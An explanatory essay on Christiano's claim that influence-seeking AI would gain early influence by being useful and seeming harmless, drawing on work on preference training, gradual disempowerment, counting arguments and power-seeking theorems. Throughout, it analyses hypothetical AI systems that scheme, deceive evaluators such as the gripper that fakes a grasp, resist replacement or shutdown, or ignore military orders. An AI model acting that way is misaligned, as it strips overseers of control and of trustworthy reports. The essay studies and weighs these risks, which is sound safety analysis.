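# How AI systems could gain influence early on by being useful and seeming harmless

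## Where the idea comes from

An influence-seeking AI system behaves in ways that tend to gain or keep influence, meaning control over money, decisions, people's beliefs or armed force. In March 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano claimed that such systems would start out by doing useful work and giving nobody a reason to suspect harm, and that people who liked the results would hand them more to do. He made this claim in *What failure looks like*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about how the development of AI could end badly.

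The claim takes up only a couple of sentences in a long post. Christiano's worry starts from the fact that developers do not write an AI system's behaviour by hand, so a reader needs to know roughly how they make these systems to see why anyone would believe the claim.

### How training works

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A modern AI system is mostly a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. After billions or trillions of examples, the trained system can draft a contract or repair a program, but its developers still understand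 its inner workings poorly.

Training improves a system by raising a score, called the training objective, which differs between stages. During pre-training, the network learns from huge quantities of text, images and sound, and for text the score is roughly how well it predicts what comes next. Post-training then makes the result usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the system produces outputs, each output receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can often check a maths answer or a piece of code, but it usually can't check a letter of condolence or a piece of advice, so the score for those has to come from human judgement.

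Human judgement is slow and expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way to stretch a little of it over a long training run, using Atari games and simulated robots as test cases. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the preference model, learns to predict those picks. It gives each moment of behaviour a number and adds the numbers up over the clip. If the two clips have totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

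$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the first clip totals 2 and the second totals 1, for instance, the model predicts that the person will choose the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed that judges answer at random one time in ten, since people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system to get the highest predicted score, and new clips of its behaviour go back to the judges.

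This worked with very little human effort. The judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and most of the original tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time. DeepMind (2017) reported that it took around 900 judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious scoring formula.

But a system trained this way is rewarded for behaviour that a model predicts a person would prefer on seeing it, which can differ from behaviour that is actually good. The developers ran into this problem at once. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the company's own account of the work, describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the person judging the clip to be holding it. Training reinforced the movement because it scored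 well, and the robot need not have had any wish to deceive.

Developers still use human preferences to train leading models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, which describes the model of that name, mentions data from users and human trainers, as well as reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. Automatic checks do more of the scoring than they did in 2017, where such checks are possible. The basic arrangement is still the one Christiano had in mind, in which developers choose how to score behaviour and training finds behaviour that scores well.

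### The two parts of the post

Christiano thought failure would probably look different from the familiar picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. His account of failure has two parts.

Part I is about measurement. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would lead to the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Trial and error suits goals with quick, measurable results, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. So Christiano expected society to become very good at improving whatever it can measure. Police forces would reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by suppressing complaints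 and hiding their failures. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while advisers falsely persuaded them that their money was having an effect on the world.

For a while people would notice such problems and patch them, but later the patching would become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. Christiano expected informed people to disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, partly because everyone really would be getting richer.

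Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, went through Part I step by step and found that it did little to explain an important point, why society could not just change course. Clarke suggested several reasons, including competition, lobbying and dependence on the systems, and looked for historical cases. The most instructive for Christiano's early stage is the colonisation of New Zealand. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land. Each Māori tribe was better off trading than refusing, and the two sides' goals were fairly compatible at first. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. The case shows that a group can lose control of its future through exchanges that looked good at the time. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, and the settlers had their own aims from the beginning, while it is disputed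 whether AI systems would.

Part II introduces such aims. An aim here is whatever a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not the system is conscious. Training searches through a vast range of possible behaviour and keeps what scores well. Christiano worried that the search might turn up systems that seek influence, and that these would score well too, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. He compared them with organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, all of which tend to spread unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. He wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that they would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

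The two parts are easy to confuse, and Christiano saw no sharp distinction between a system whose measure has broken down and one that was never pursuing the measure. But they call for different evidence. The police department in Part I does harm because someone gave it a poor target. In Part II, the target could be sensible, and the problem is that the system meets it as a means to another goal.

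### The early stage

The claim about usefulness belongs to Part II. Early on, Christiano wrote, systems of this kind would gain most of their influence by "making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible." He then named three channels:

- **Paid services.** The systems do useful work in the economy and earn money, "for them and their owners".
- **Policy recommendations.** They give advice that seems reasonable, and more people consult them as a result.
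- **Making people happy.** They try to help people feel good.

Both the systems and their owners profit from the services, so the owners have good reason to want more of them. Christiano describes the advice only as *apparently* reasonable, so it may or may not be good. He did not explain how making people happy, the third channel, leads to influence, but one plausible explanation is that people return to what pleases them. The list ends in "etc.", so he did not mean it to be complete. He added that the problems of Part I would still exist in this world, so a system that tells users what they like to hear might be seeking influence or might just be maximizing a badly chosen score.

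Put in order, the whole story has four steps:

1. Training produces some systems that seek influence, and those systems pass their developers' tests and go into use.
2. They gain influence by behaving well. People pay them, consult them and enjoy using them, and so give them more to do.
3. Observers find this conduct hard to tell from honest helpfulness, because good work is what a helpful system would produce as well.
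4. At some later point the systems' incentives change. Good conduct is no longer the best way to keep or extend their influence, and they stop behaving as people intended.

Useful AI systems are already visibly gaining influence, and this would happen even if all of them were harmless. The danger depends on two further claims, that some systems seek influence from the start and that their behaviour would later become harmful. A sceptic can reject either claim and still accept the rest of the argument. No system would seek influence if training reliably produced systems that simply do what people want, and the harm may never happen if people can still easily take influence back.

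Christiano still expected occasional serious failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if society deals promptly with every small failure, it may never see a medium-sized one, and he doubted that people would agree on burdensome precautions without a clear warning.

### How much Christiano was claiming

He offered all this as a plausible picture and warned against reading it as a forecast, writing that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. The post describes what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their makers want. In the discussion below the post, Christiano said that in his median outcome people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. The four steps therefore depend on a failure that he thought less likely than not.

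Christiano's scenario also assumes that AI is deployed fairly broadly and that progress is slow enough to allow this, perhaps over several years. A system can earn money and a reputation only if it is widely used. He conceded that broad deployment becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If progress were very fast, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory, where a system would have far fewer customers. His later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, still describes broad use, with many kinds of AI systems working throughout the economy, some simple and well understood and others less so.

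Part of that assumption has come true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts almost a billion people who use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, and it describes a growing number of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. This level of use is still some way short of what the later stages of the post require. Clarke read Part I as assuming that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy.

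Christiano noted near the top of the post that none of its concerns were new. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) lists him among writers on the general worry, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. Christiano wanted a version set in something like business as usual. If a story of AI catastrophe depends on a sudden leap in capability or on a war, a reader who finds that event far-fetched will dismiss the risk too. He hoped that an undramatic setting would let people say whether they were objecting to the risk itself or to the dramatic event.

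The drawback of his approach is vagueness. One commenter reread the post to quote its examples of influence-seeking systems, found that they included very little about what the systems would actually be doing, and became less confident in the scenario. That complaint seems fair for the early stage too. The post describes each channel in a single clause and gives no example of a system gaining influence through any of them.

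### A bookkeeping assistant

Suppose the owner of several shops gives an AI assistant the accounts of one of them. The books balance every month. The assistant finds a duplicate invoice that a human bookkeeper had missed, and the owner gives it the accounts of the other shops, then permission to pay suppliers. After a year, the assistant handles most of the firm's money.

An observer could infer from this that the assistant is good at this kind of work, at least on the accounts that somebody checked, and that its influence has grown. The observer could measure that growth in payments per month. The beneficiaries are also fairly clear, since the owner has saved money and the company that sells the assistant has earned some.

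The assistant might be aiming for accurate books, for the owner's approval, which accurate books have so far earned, or for control of more accounts, which accurate books have been the best available way to get. Any of these aims would have produced the same year of ledgers, so the owner can't tell from the ledgers which one the assistant has. The ledgers aren't evidence of a bad aim either, and an owner who grew suspicious because the work was excellent would be reasoning badly.

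To learn more, the observer would need a situation in which the three aims would lead to different actions, and a month of ordinary invoices doesn't provide one. Suppose a cheap, simple program that could do the whole job comes on the market, and the owner asks the assistant whether to switch. An assistant that aimed to control the accounts would have a reason to find fault with the program, unlike one that aimed to keep accurate books.

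## What influence is, and what it means to seek it

The bookkeeping assistant controlled most of the firm's payments, whatever its goals were. How much influence a system has is therefore a separate question from whether it seeks influence, and is usually easier to answer.

A system has influence over an outcome to the degree that the outcome would differ if the system acted differently. An AI assistant that pays a company's suppliers has influence over when they get their money, because it could pay them a month late. This definition doesn't depend on motives, so even a traffic light has influence over who crosses a junction first.

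### Measuring the difference

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical version of this idea for a system that can only give advice. Suppose a driver asks an app for directions. On a share $\varepsilon$ of her trips she does what the app recommends, and on the rest she takes the route she would have taken anyway. Oberman defines the adviser's power as the biggest change it could make to her behaviour:

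$$\text{Dev} = \sup_{\sigma}\ \text{TV}\left(f^{\sigma},\ f^{0}\right)$$

Here $f^{0}$ describes which situations she would be in without the app and what she would do in each, with the near future counting for more. $f^{\sigma}$ describes the same thing when the app chooses its messages using strategy $\sigma$. Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two descriptions give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The "sup" means that we take the largest value of TV over all strategies.

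Suppose a commuter always takes the bridge when left to herself, and follows a navigation app's recommendation 40% of the time. If the app recommends the bridge every day, it doesn't change her trips. But if it recommended the tunnel every day, she would take it on 40% of days. Power here measures how much the app could change her choice, so its power over a single trip is 0.4 even if it never recommends the tunnel.

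Oberman also lets her reliance change with use:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Each message builds reliance at a rate $\eta$, and reliance fades at a rate $\delta$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for instance, a driver who starts out ignoring the app has about a 44% chance of following it after twelve trips, and her reliance levels off near 83%. In this model, a message can build reliance even when it recommends what she would have done anyway. The app's influence can therefore grow before it ever changes her route, and someone who checked only for changed routes would miss that growth.

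The model leaves out a common way of using advice. A driver who hears "turn left" may guess that there is traffic ahead and work out a better route of her own, so the advice has affected her without replacing her judgement. Oberman also compares her with the driver she was before she had the app, however long she has had it. Her sense of direction may fade from disuse, so after ten years it isn't obvious what "the route she would have taken anyway" means.

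### More than persuasion

Advice and making people happy are two of the three channels Christiano named, so a reader could easily take "influence" to mean influence over people's minds. Dylan Matthews read it that way in his article about the post for the news site Vox. He pointed out that a founder has to influence investors and anyone who wants a law passed has to influence members of Congress. He concluded that machine learning would probably produce programs that are extremely good at influencing people.

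In the comments on *What failure looks like*, one reader objected that Matthews had mistaken the source of the problem, which was systems that increase their power and numbers, and that persuading people is only one way to do that. Christiano agreed and thought his use of the word "influence" had probably caused the misunderstanding. He counted "controls the military" as a central example of influence. He still preferred "influence" to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is.

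An automated army that never spoke to anyone could have enormous influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three ways AI systems could disempower people, according to a 2024 paper by Bales. The systems could exercise power over people directly, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. Persuasion could contribute to any of these, and so could control of a port. Influence can also come from agenda control, which means choosing which options a decision-maker sees.

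### The system's influence and its owner's

Several parties can have influence over the same payment. The company that sells the bookkeeping assistant could update it to pay suppliers in a different order, so the payments depend on the company as well as on the assistant.

It helps to imagine that they disagree. If the company orders a change and the assistant carries it out, the company has the last word, and the assistant has influence only for as long as the company lets it. If the assistant could ignore the order and the company couldn't stop it, the influence would be the assistant's own. The same goes for money, which strengthens a system's own position only if the system can decide how to spend it. (Economists use the term agency rent for what an agent gains beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the principal can't see everything it knows and does.)

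*What failure looks like* describes an extreme case. As armies become more automated, military leaders might give an order and find that the machines don't carry it out. They might panic and respond forcefully, only for that response to fail in the same way. Their formal authority would be unchanged. Before the machines failed to follow an order, an observer would have had trouble telling whether the leaders or the machines were in control.

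### Four meanings of "seek"

A system might want influence for its own sake. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls such a system an influence-seeker. The post uses "influence" more narrowly than Christiano did, to mean influence over how the AI behaves in deployment. A typical influence-seeker wants to be the one doing the work, so it would accept a lower score in training if a high one would lead its developers to replace it.

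A system might also want influence as a means to something else. Redwood Research calls such a system a schemer. A schemer and an influence-seeker could behave identically day to day, but an influence-seeker usually cares about getting through the current round of selection or the current deployment, while a schemer may care about what happens decades later. Christiano's phrase "influence-seeking" covers both. He wrote of patterns that want to expand their own influence, and of a wide variety of goals that could lead to influence-seeking behaviour.

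Influence-seeking behaviour can also spread through selection, without any plan, just as weeds take over a garden because the ones that spread leave more weeds. Christiano thought the concern applied equally to trial and error in automatic training and in engineers' attempts to design a better automated company.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate selection from planning by distinguishing incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also describe a test from earlier work, which is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects on the world. Suppose an assistant flatters its users, and the flattery stops bringing them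 back. If it was flattering them as part of a plan to bring them back, it would try something else. If it had only learned the habit, it would carry on until further training removed it. The test is hard to run in practice, and Carroll and colleagues say researchers have not agreed on what counts as planning in a trained system.

Finally, a developer or owner may seek influence through the system, as a newspaper owner may through a newspaper. Carroll and colleagues set aside such deliberate use to study what systems do without it, but they insist that designers are responsible either way.

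### Five cases that look alike

In each case, people come back because the work is good, and someone's influence grows as a result. The feed example comes from Carroll and colleagues, and the others are thought experiments.

Suppose almost every household in a country files its taxes with the same program, which programmers wrote line by line. Changing how it treats one deduction would move a lot of money, so the program has a lot of influence. The company gains most from this because it decides what the program does, and it may well have sought that position. The program itself doesn't seek influence. Selection could still be at work, though, if the company tries many designs and keeps the ones that retain customers. A design that made it awkward to move old records elsewhere might survive without anyone having planned it. If a trained system replaced the program, it would be seeking influence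 if it steered people towards complicated filings that only it could handle, and stopped once this no longer brought them back.

A recommender system trained to keep people engaged might learn to lead users into a long video series, because people hate to abandon something they have already put hours into. The system gains influence over what people watch, and its owner gains an audience. The owner is seeking attention and may not want to change anyone's tastes. Whether the system has an incentive to change them depends on how developers score it. If it gets credit for months of engagement, and not only for the next click, it gains by turning people into users who are easier to hold. Even then, it may not have learned to do so. Researchers could test this by retraining it on simulated users whose tastes never change. If it still pushed the same long series, something other than the benefit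 of changing tastes would explain the behavior.

An assistant might do careful work because careful work keeps it in use. Both the assistant and its maker then gain influence, and the assistant is seeking it. One could test whether it wants influence for its own sake by offering to replace it with a successor that would serve any further aim just as well. The assistant could accept if it wanted influence only as a means, but it would refuse if it wanted influence itself. If it worked just as carefully when doing so would get it replaced, it probably wasn't seeking influence at all. Even real influence-seeking may be tolerable when the system is easily satisfied. Redwood Research suggests, for example, that developers might be able to strike a deal with an AI that is content to help review code changes alongside other AIs.

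An assistant that is secretly loyal to its owner could look the same to its users as one that seeks influence for itself. Suppose a ministry relies on an assistant that writes excellent reports, except for the few that touch on the interests of the company that built it. As long as the company can redirect the assistant, the company is the one seeking and gaining influence. The company could check whether it still can by ordering the assistant to stop favouring it and to hand its work to a rival's product. If the assistant refused, it would have acquired an aim of its own. The ministry can't run this check because it doesn't know about the loyalty and the assistant doesn't take such orders from it.

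Seeking influence by doing good work is not wrong in itself. A human doctor who wants more patients is openly seeking influence, since they bring her income and a say in more people's health. Few people would object, because patients can go elsewhere, other doctors can check her work, and she can only see so many people in a day. People would object if she told healthy patients to keep coming back, or bought every other practice in town.

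### Losing influence when no system seeks it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future even if no AI system sought influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so businesses mostly employ people to make things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When a government can live off oil revenue instead, it has less reason to listen to its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect. If AI does most of the work and its profits pay most of the taxes,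 firms and governments will have less need to keep people prosperous or content. People will also have less deliberate control, because they will earn less, have less to spend and gain little by going on strike.

AI systems can gain influence without anyone planning it, even if each system does exactly what its user asked. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. The winners can then lobby for looser rules that let them automate further.

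The outcome could be mild or severe. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people might be richer than ever while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have become marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

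Whether this happens without influence-seeking depends on the meaning of "seek". Firms that hand over control survive and others don't, so selection acts on firms without anyone planning it. Christiano allowed for something similar when he wrote that the dangerous reasoning might be spread across an economy of interacting agents. Part I of his post, about society getting better at raising the wrong measures, is also closer to *Gradual Disempowerment* than to Part II. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the post as an argument that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That fits Part I, but Part II ends in a sudden breakdown.

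In both accounts, people give AI systems more to do because the systems are useful, until the authority people still hold no longer controls anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in individual conversations with chatbots, adds an earlier stage in which people fall behind other people who work with AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats gradual drift and the optimisation of a single powerful system as independent routes to the same end state, and concludes that the end state should be the main concern. This is reasonable advice about what to watch for, but a government trying to prevent that end state would still need to know how it could come about.

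If developers learned to build systems that reliably do what their users want, Part II of Christiano's story would stop at its first step. Kulveit and colleagues would still expect people to lose influence, because competition between firms and between states would continue. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also writes in its overview, *Gradual disempowerment*, that the risk could remain after developers had prevented power-seeking, but the organisation is very uncertain how likely the risk is. One objection it lists is that advanced AI would help people deal with the problem. This seems partly right. Good advice could show a company's board that it was losing control of the business, but it wouldn't remove the board's fear that the share price would collapse if the board overruled its AI systems, which is one of the pressures 80,000 Hours describes.

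The two accounts also differ on what would happen when people tried to take influence back. An influence-seeking system would resist, or would cooperate until resistance was likely to work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the systems could give it up on request, and the resistance would come from shareholders and ministers afraid of falling behind. Christiano thought the final loss of control would most likely come during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, while gradual disempowerment doesn't require one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would be useful, but a rise in them wouldn't favour either account, because both predict it.

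Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people could redirect or reverse the trend by interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, and that companies will use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion. But they mostly assume that competition will weaken opposition, and Jedlička is right that opposition has sometimes changed the course of a technology. His historical examples, which he calls mainly heuristic, can't show how often it would succeed against AI.

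His objection is weaker against Christiano's early stage. Competition between firms does nothing in particular to keep people calm, and workers who lose their jobs have an obvious grievance. An influence-seeking system would have a reason to avoid provoking them, for example by not taking over the most visible jobs until it no longer needed people's goodwill.

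## Why training could favour systems that seek influence

A system that seeks influence has a reason to behave well for now. But developers don't set out to build such systems, so Christiano's story needs an explanation of how they could end up with one anyway. The argument in *What failure looks like* has four parts:

1. Training searches through many possible systems and keeps what scores well.
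2. A capable system that sought influence would score well too.
3. Many different aims make influence useful, while the aim the developers intended is a narrow target.
4. Training may therefore arrive at a system that seeks influence, and developers can't weed it out by score alone.

### Searching and scoring

"Searching" is a loose description of what training does. The algorithm starts with a single network and makes small changes to its weights, rather than comparing millions of finished systems and picking the best one. The result depends on where the network started and on which small changes raised the score, so training might never reach a particular system even if that system would score perfectly.

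The second part holds only for a system that knows enough about its own position to see that good work leads to more use. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call this knowledge situational awareness. It includes knowing which behaviour human supervisors are looking for and how people might use copies of the system later. They asked an early version of GPT-4 questions about topics such as its architecture and training, and it got 85% right. Answering such questions is easier than using the same facts unprompted to decide what to do, and only the second ability would help a system seek influence.

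The system also has to plan. Ngo and colleagues counted a system as planning towards a goal if it represents outcomes it could affect, predicts which actions would lead to them, and consistently chooses actions that it predicts will lead to the outcomes it favours. They considered it an open question how far existing systems did this, but expected it to become more common because planning is useful for long tasks and developers want systems that can do them.

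A program that learned to steer a boat in a racing game got points for picking up power-ups, and it collected them without completing the race properly. A commenter on Christiano's post asked why the program didn't finish the race, which might have fooled its developers into trusting it and leaving the game running. Finishing the race probably wasn't what raised its score, so training would have discouraged the trick. An influence-seeking system does well in training by doing whatever is rewarded, and its developers' real wishes matter only as far as the score reflects them.

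Seeking influence may also take slightly more computation. A helpful system can just do the task, but an influence-seeking one has to work out that doing the task serves its aim, and perhaps keep track of a cover story. If training favours systems that use less computation, it would slightly favour the helpful one. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and it could be tiny for a system that already reasons at length.

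The fourth part follows if the others hold, since two systems that give the same answers get the same score. Christiano added that giving more influence to systems that seem nice could backfire, because seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence.

### Whether gradual training helps

Christiano himself offered a reason for optimism. Because training changes a system a little at a time, the system might acquire roughly the right aim while it is still too simple to realise that behaving well would gain it influence. At that stage, seeking influence wouldn't improve its score, so training wouldn't reinforce it.

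Christiano argued that as training continues, the system eventually becomes sophisticated, though its idea of the goal may still be imperfect. Training could then raise the system's score either by improving that idea or by making the system slightly more inclined to seek influence. He thought both changes would raise the score equally well.

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant aims for accurate books but doesn't realise that unpaid invoices count as debts, and reviewers mark it down. Either of two changes would fix the errors. The assistant could learn that accurate books include these debts. Or it could start to care a little more about passing review, because assistants that pass review get more accounts, and then record the debts because reviewers look for them.

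So the score doesn't favour the better change. But that doesn't make the two changes equally likely, and Christiano's answer seems hasty here. Learning a fact about invoices looks like a smaller change than acquiring a new motive, and once the assistant has learned the fact, the new motive adds nothing to its score. His answer is stronger when the judges are consistently wrong. If they prefer tidy books to correct ones, a better understanding of accuracy would lower the assistant's score, while attention to what the judges like would raise it. But even then, the score would favour an assistant that aims for approval at least as much as one that aims for influence.

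Developers pre-train language models before using human judgements to shape their conduct. By the time this later training starts, a model has already learned a great deal about people, companies and AI training, so a lack of knowledge no longer prevents it from scheming. It has also learned much about what people want, which could make the intended aim easier to learn.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, emphasises the second effect. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no, because the point was to save lives without causing needless harm. Answers like this make older worries about machines that take instructions absurdly literally look less serious. But the answer,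 like the bookkeeping assistant's ledgers, is weak evidence about the aim behind it.

### Counting possible aims

The third part of the argument, which Carlsmith developed in a report on schemers, has attracted the most criticism. A system that behaves well because it wants what its developers want needs a fairly specific aim, whereas a schemer could want almost anything that good behaviour now would help it get later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than helpful systems, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

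Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They take an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of complete answer tables that get all 992 examples right is

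$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

This number has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those tables give nonsense answers to problems the network hasn't seen. If training picked a table at random, the network would learn nonsense, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

Researchers can also build the bad networks deliberately. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. The weights of these networks were usually close to those of good networks, yet ordinary training kept missing the bad ones.

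Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we list the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with a classic puzzle, in which we draw a random straight line across a circle and compare its length with the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability that the line is longer is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Likewise, a "random" aim has no definite meaning until we specify how the aim is chosen.

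Several people defended the counting argument in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay. They said a sensible count should weight simple possibilities more heavily, because many more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one. A weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it doesn't obviously favour the intended aim, because "do what these people would want" may take more information to specify than many other aims.

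They also noted that a network that has learned nonsense about addition will fail on new problems, so anyone can catch it. But a capable schemer would get the new problems right, because right answers serve its aim. We would therefore expect networks to do well on new problems whether they were helpful or scheming.

This is a good reply, but it makes the counting less important. One sceptical commenter asked what counting adds once we have weighted the possibilities, since the weights now decide the answer. He mentioned an experiment with a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. Many odd rules would also have fitted the new levels, but training didn't find them. However, the program was far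 too simple to scheme, so the experiment doesn't show what training would do with a system that could.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has an aim stored in one place, where it could be swapped for another. They think a system learns many habits suited to different situations, and that people then describe the pattern as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates plans for operations and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that if it searched through far more plans, it would find some that happened to fool the second network, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. That would be a bad failure, but the system wouldn't be plotting to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

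On this view, we should ask how a system will behave in situations its training didn't cover. This is a better question than how many aims there are, but it doesn't resolve Christiano's worry, which was about just such a situation, where a system could safely stop doing what people want.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments can't support a figure that low, because if we don't know how training selects among aims, we also can't be confident that it selects good ones. They do offer some positive evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle cue. This evidence bears mainly on the later betrayal, since in the early stage an influence-seeker just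 keeps doing good work.

The most reasonable position is close to the one in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, whose author thinks that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training really works. In the comments, the author points out that most possible animals as clever as a mouse would have no legs. Mice have legs because of how evolution produced them, which a count of possible animals leaves out.

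### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Part of the third premise has a mathematical version. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that for most goals, in a precise sense of "most", it is best to keep options open. (A "policy" in the title is a rule for choosing actions.)

They consider a system that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. Its goal is simply the list of rewards. The power of a state $s$ is how well the system could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

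$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a goal, and $V^{*}_{R}$ is the largest total reward the system could collect under that goal. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the system can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ means the average over goals.

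Suppose the bookkeeping assistant is about to be either switched off for good or left on. If it stays on, it starts with payroll and can then stay there or move to invoices. Each of the three states (off, payroll and invoices) has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Being off has power 1/2, which is the average reward for a single state. Being on has power 2/3, because the assistant can choose the better of two jobs, and the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average. With ten jobs to choose from, being on would have power 10/11.

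To see what "most goals" means, suppose the states "off", "payroll" and "invoices" are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. There are six possible orders, and "off" is worth the most in two of them. In the other four, one of the jobs is worth the most, so an assistant that cares enough about the long run does better by staying on.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose one choice leads to every kind of future that another does, ignoring the labels on the states, and possibly to more. Take any goal and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, the first choice will be best for at least as many of the shuffled goals as the second, whatever weight future rewards are given. Being switched off leads to only one future, so it is usually the worse choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner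 and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many decision-makers that don't choose perfectly, provided that changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show which goals training produces. It relies on counting goals, as Carlsmith's argument does, so it has the same weakness. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to connect their theory to systems that really learn.

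Thorstad makes this objection with an example about himself. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we shuffled his values at random, he might prefer to rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder as options, most of the shuffled versions of him would be criminals. But his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random, so it isn't a matter of luck that he is not a criminal.

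He also suggests replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that a system can enter but never leave, such as counting sheep in many different ways. Dreamland contains more futures than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If systems would in fact go there, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But a sensible system might stay out because it sees that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what systems would do.

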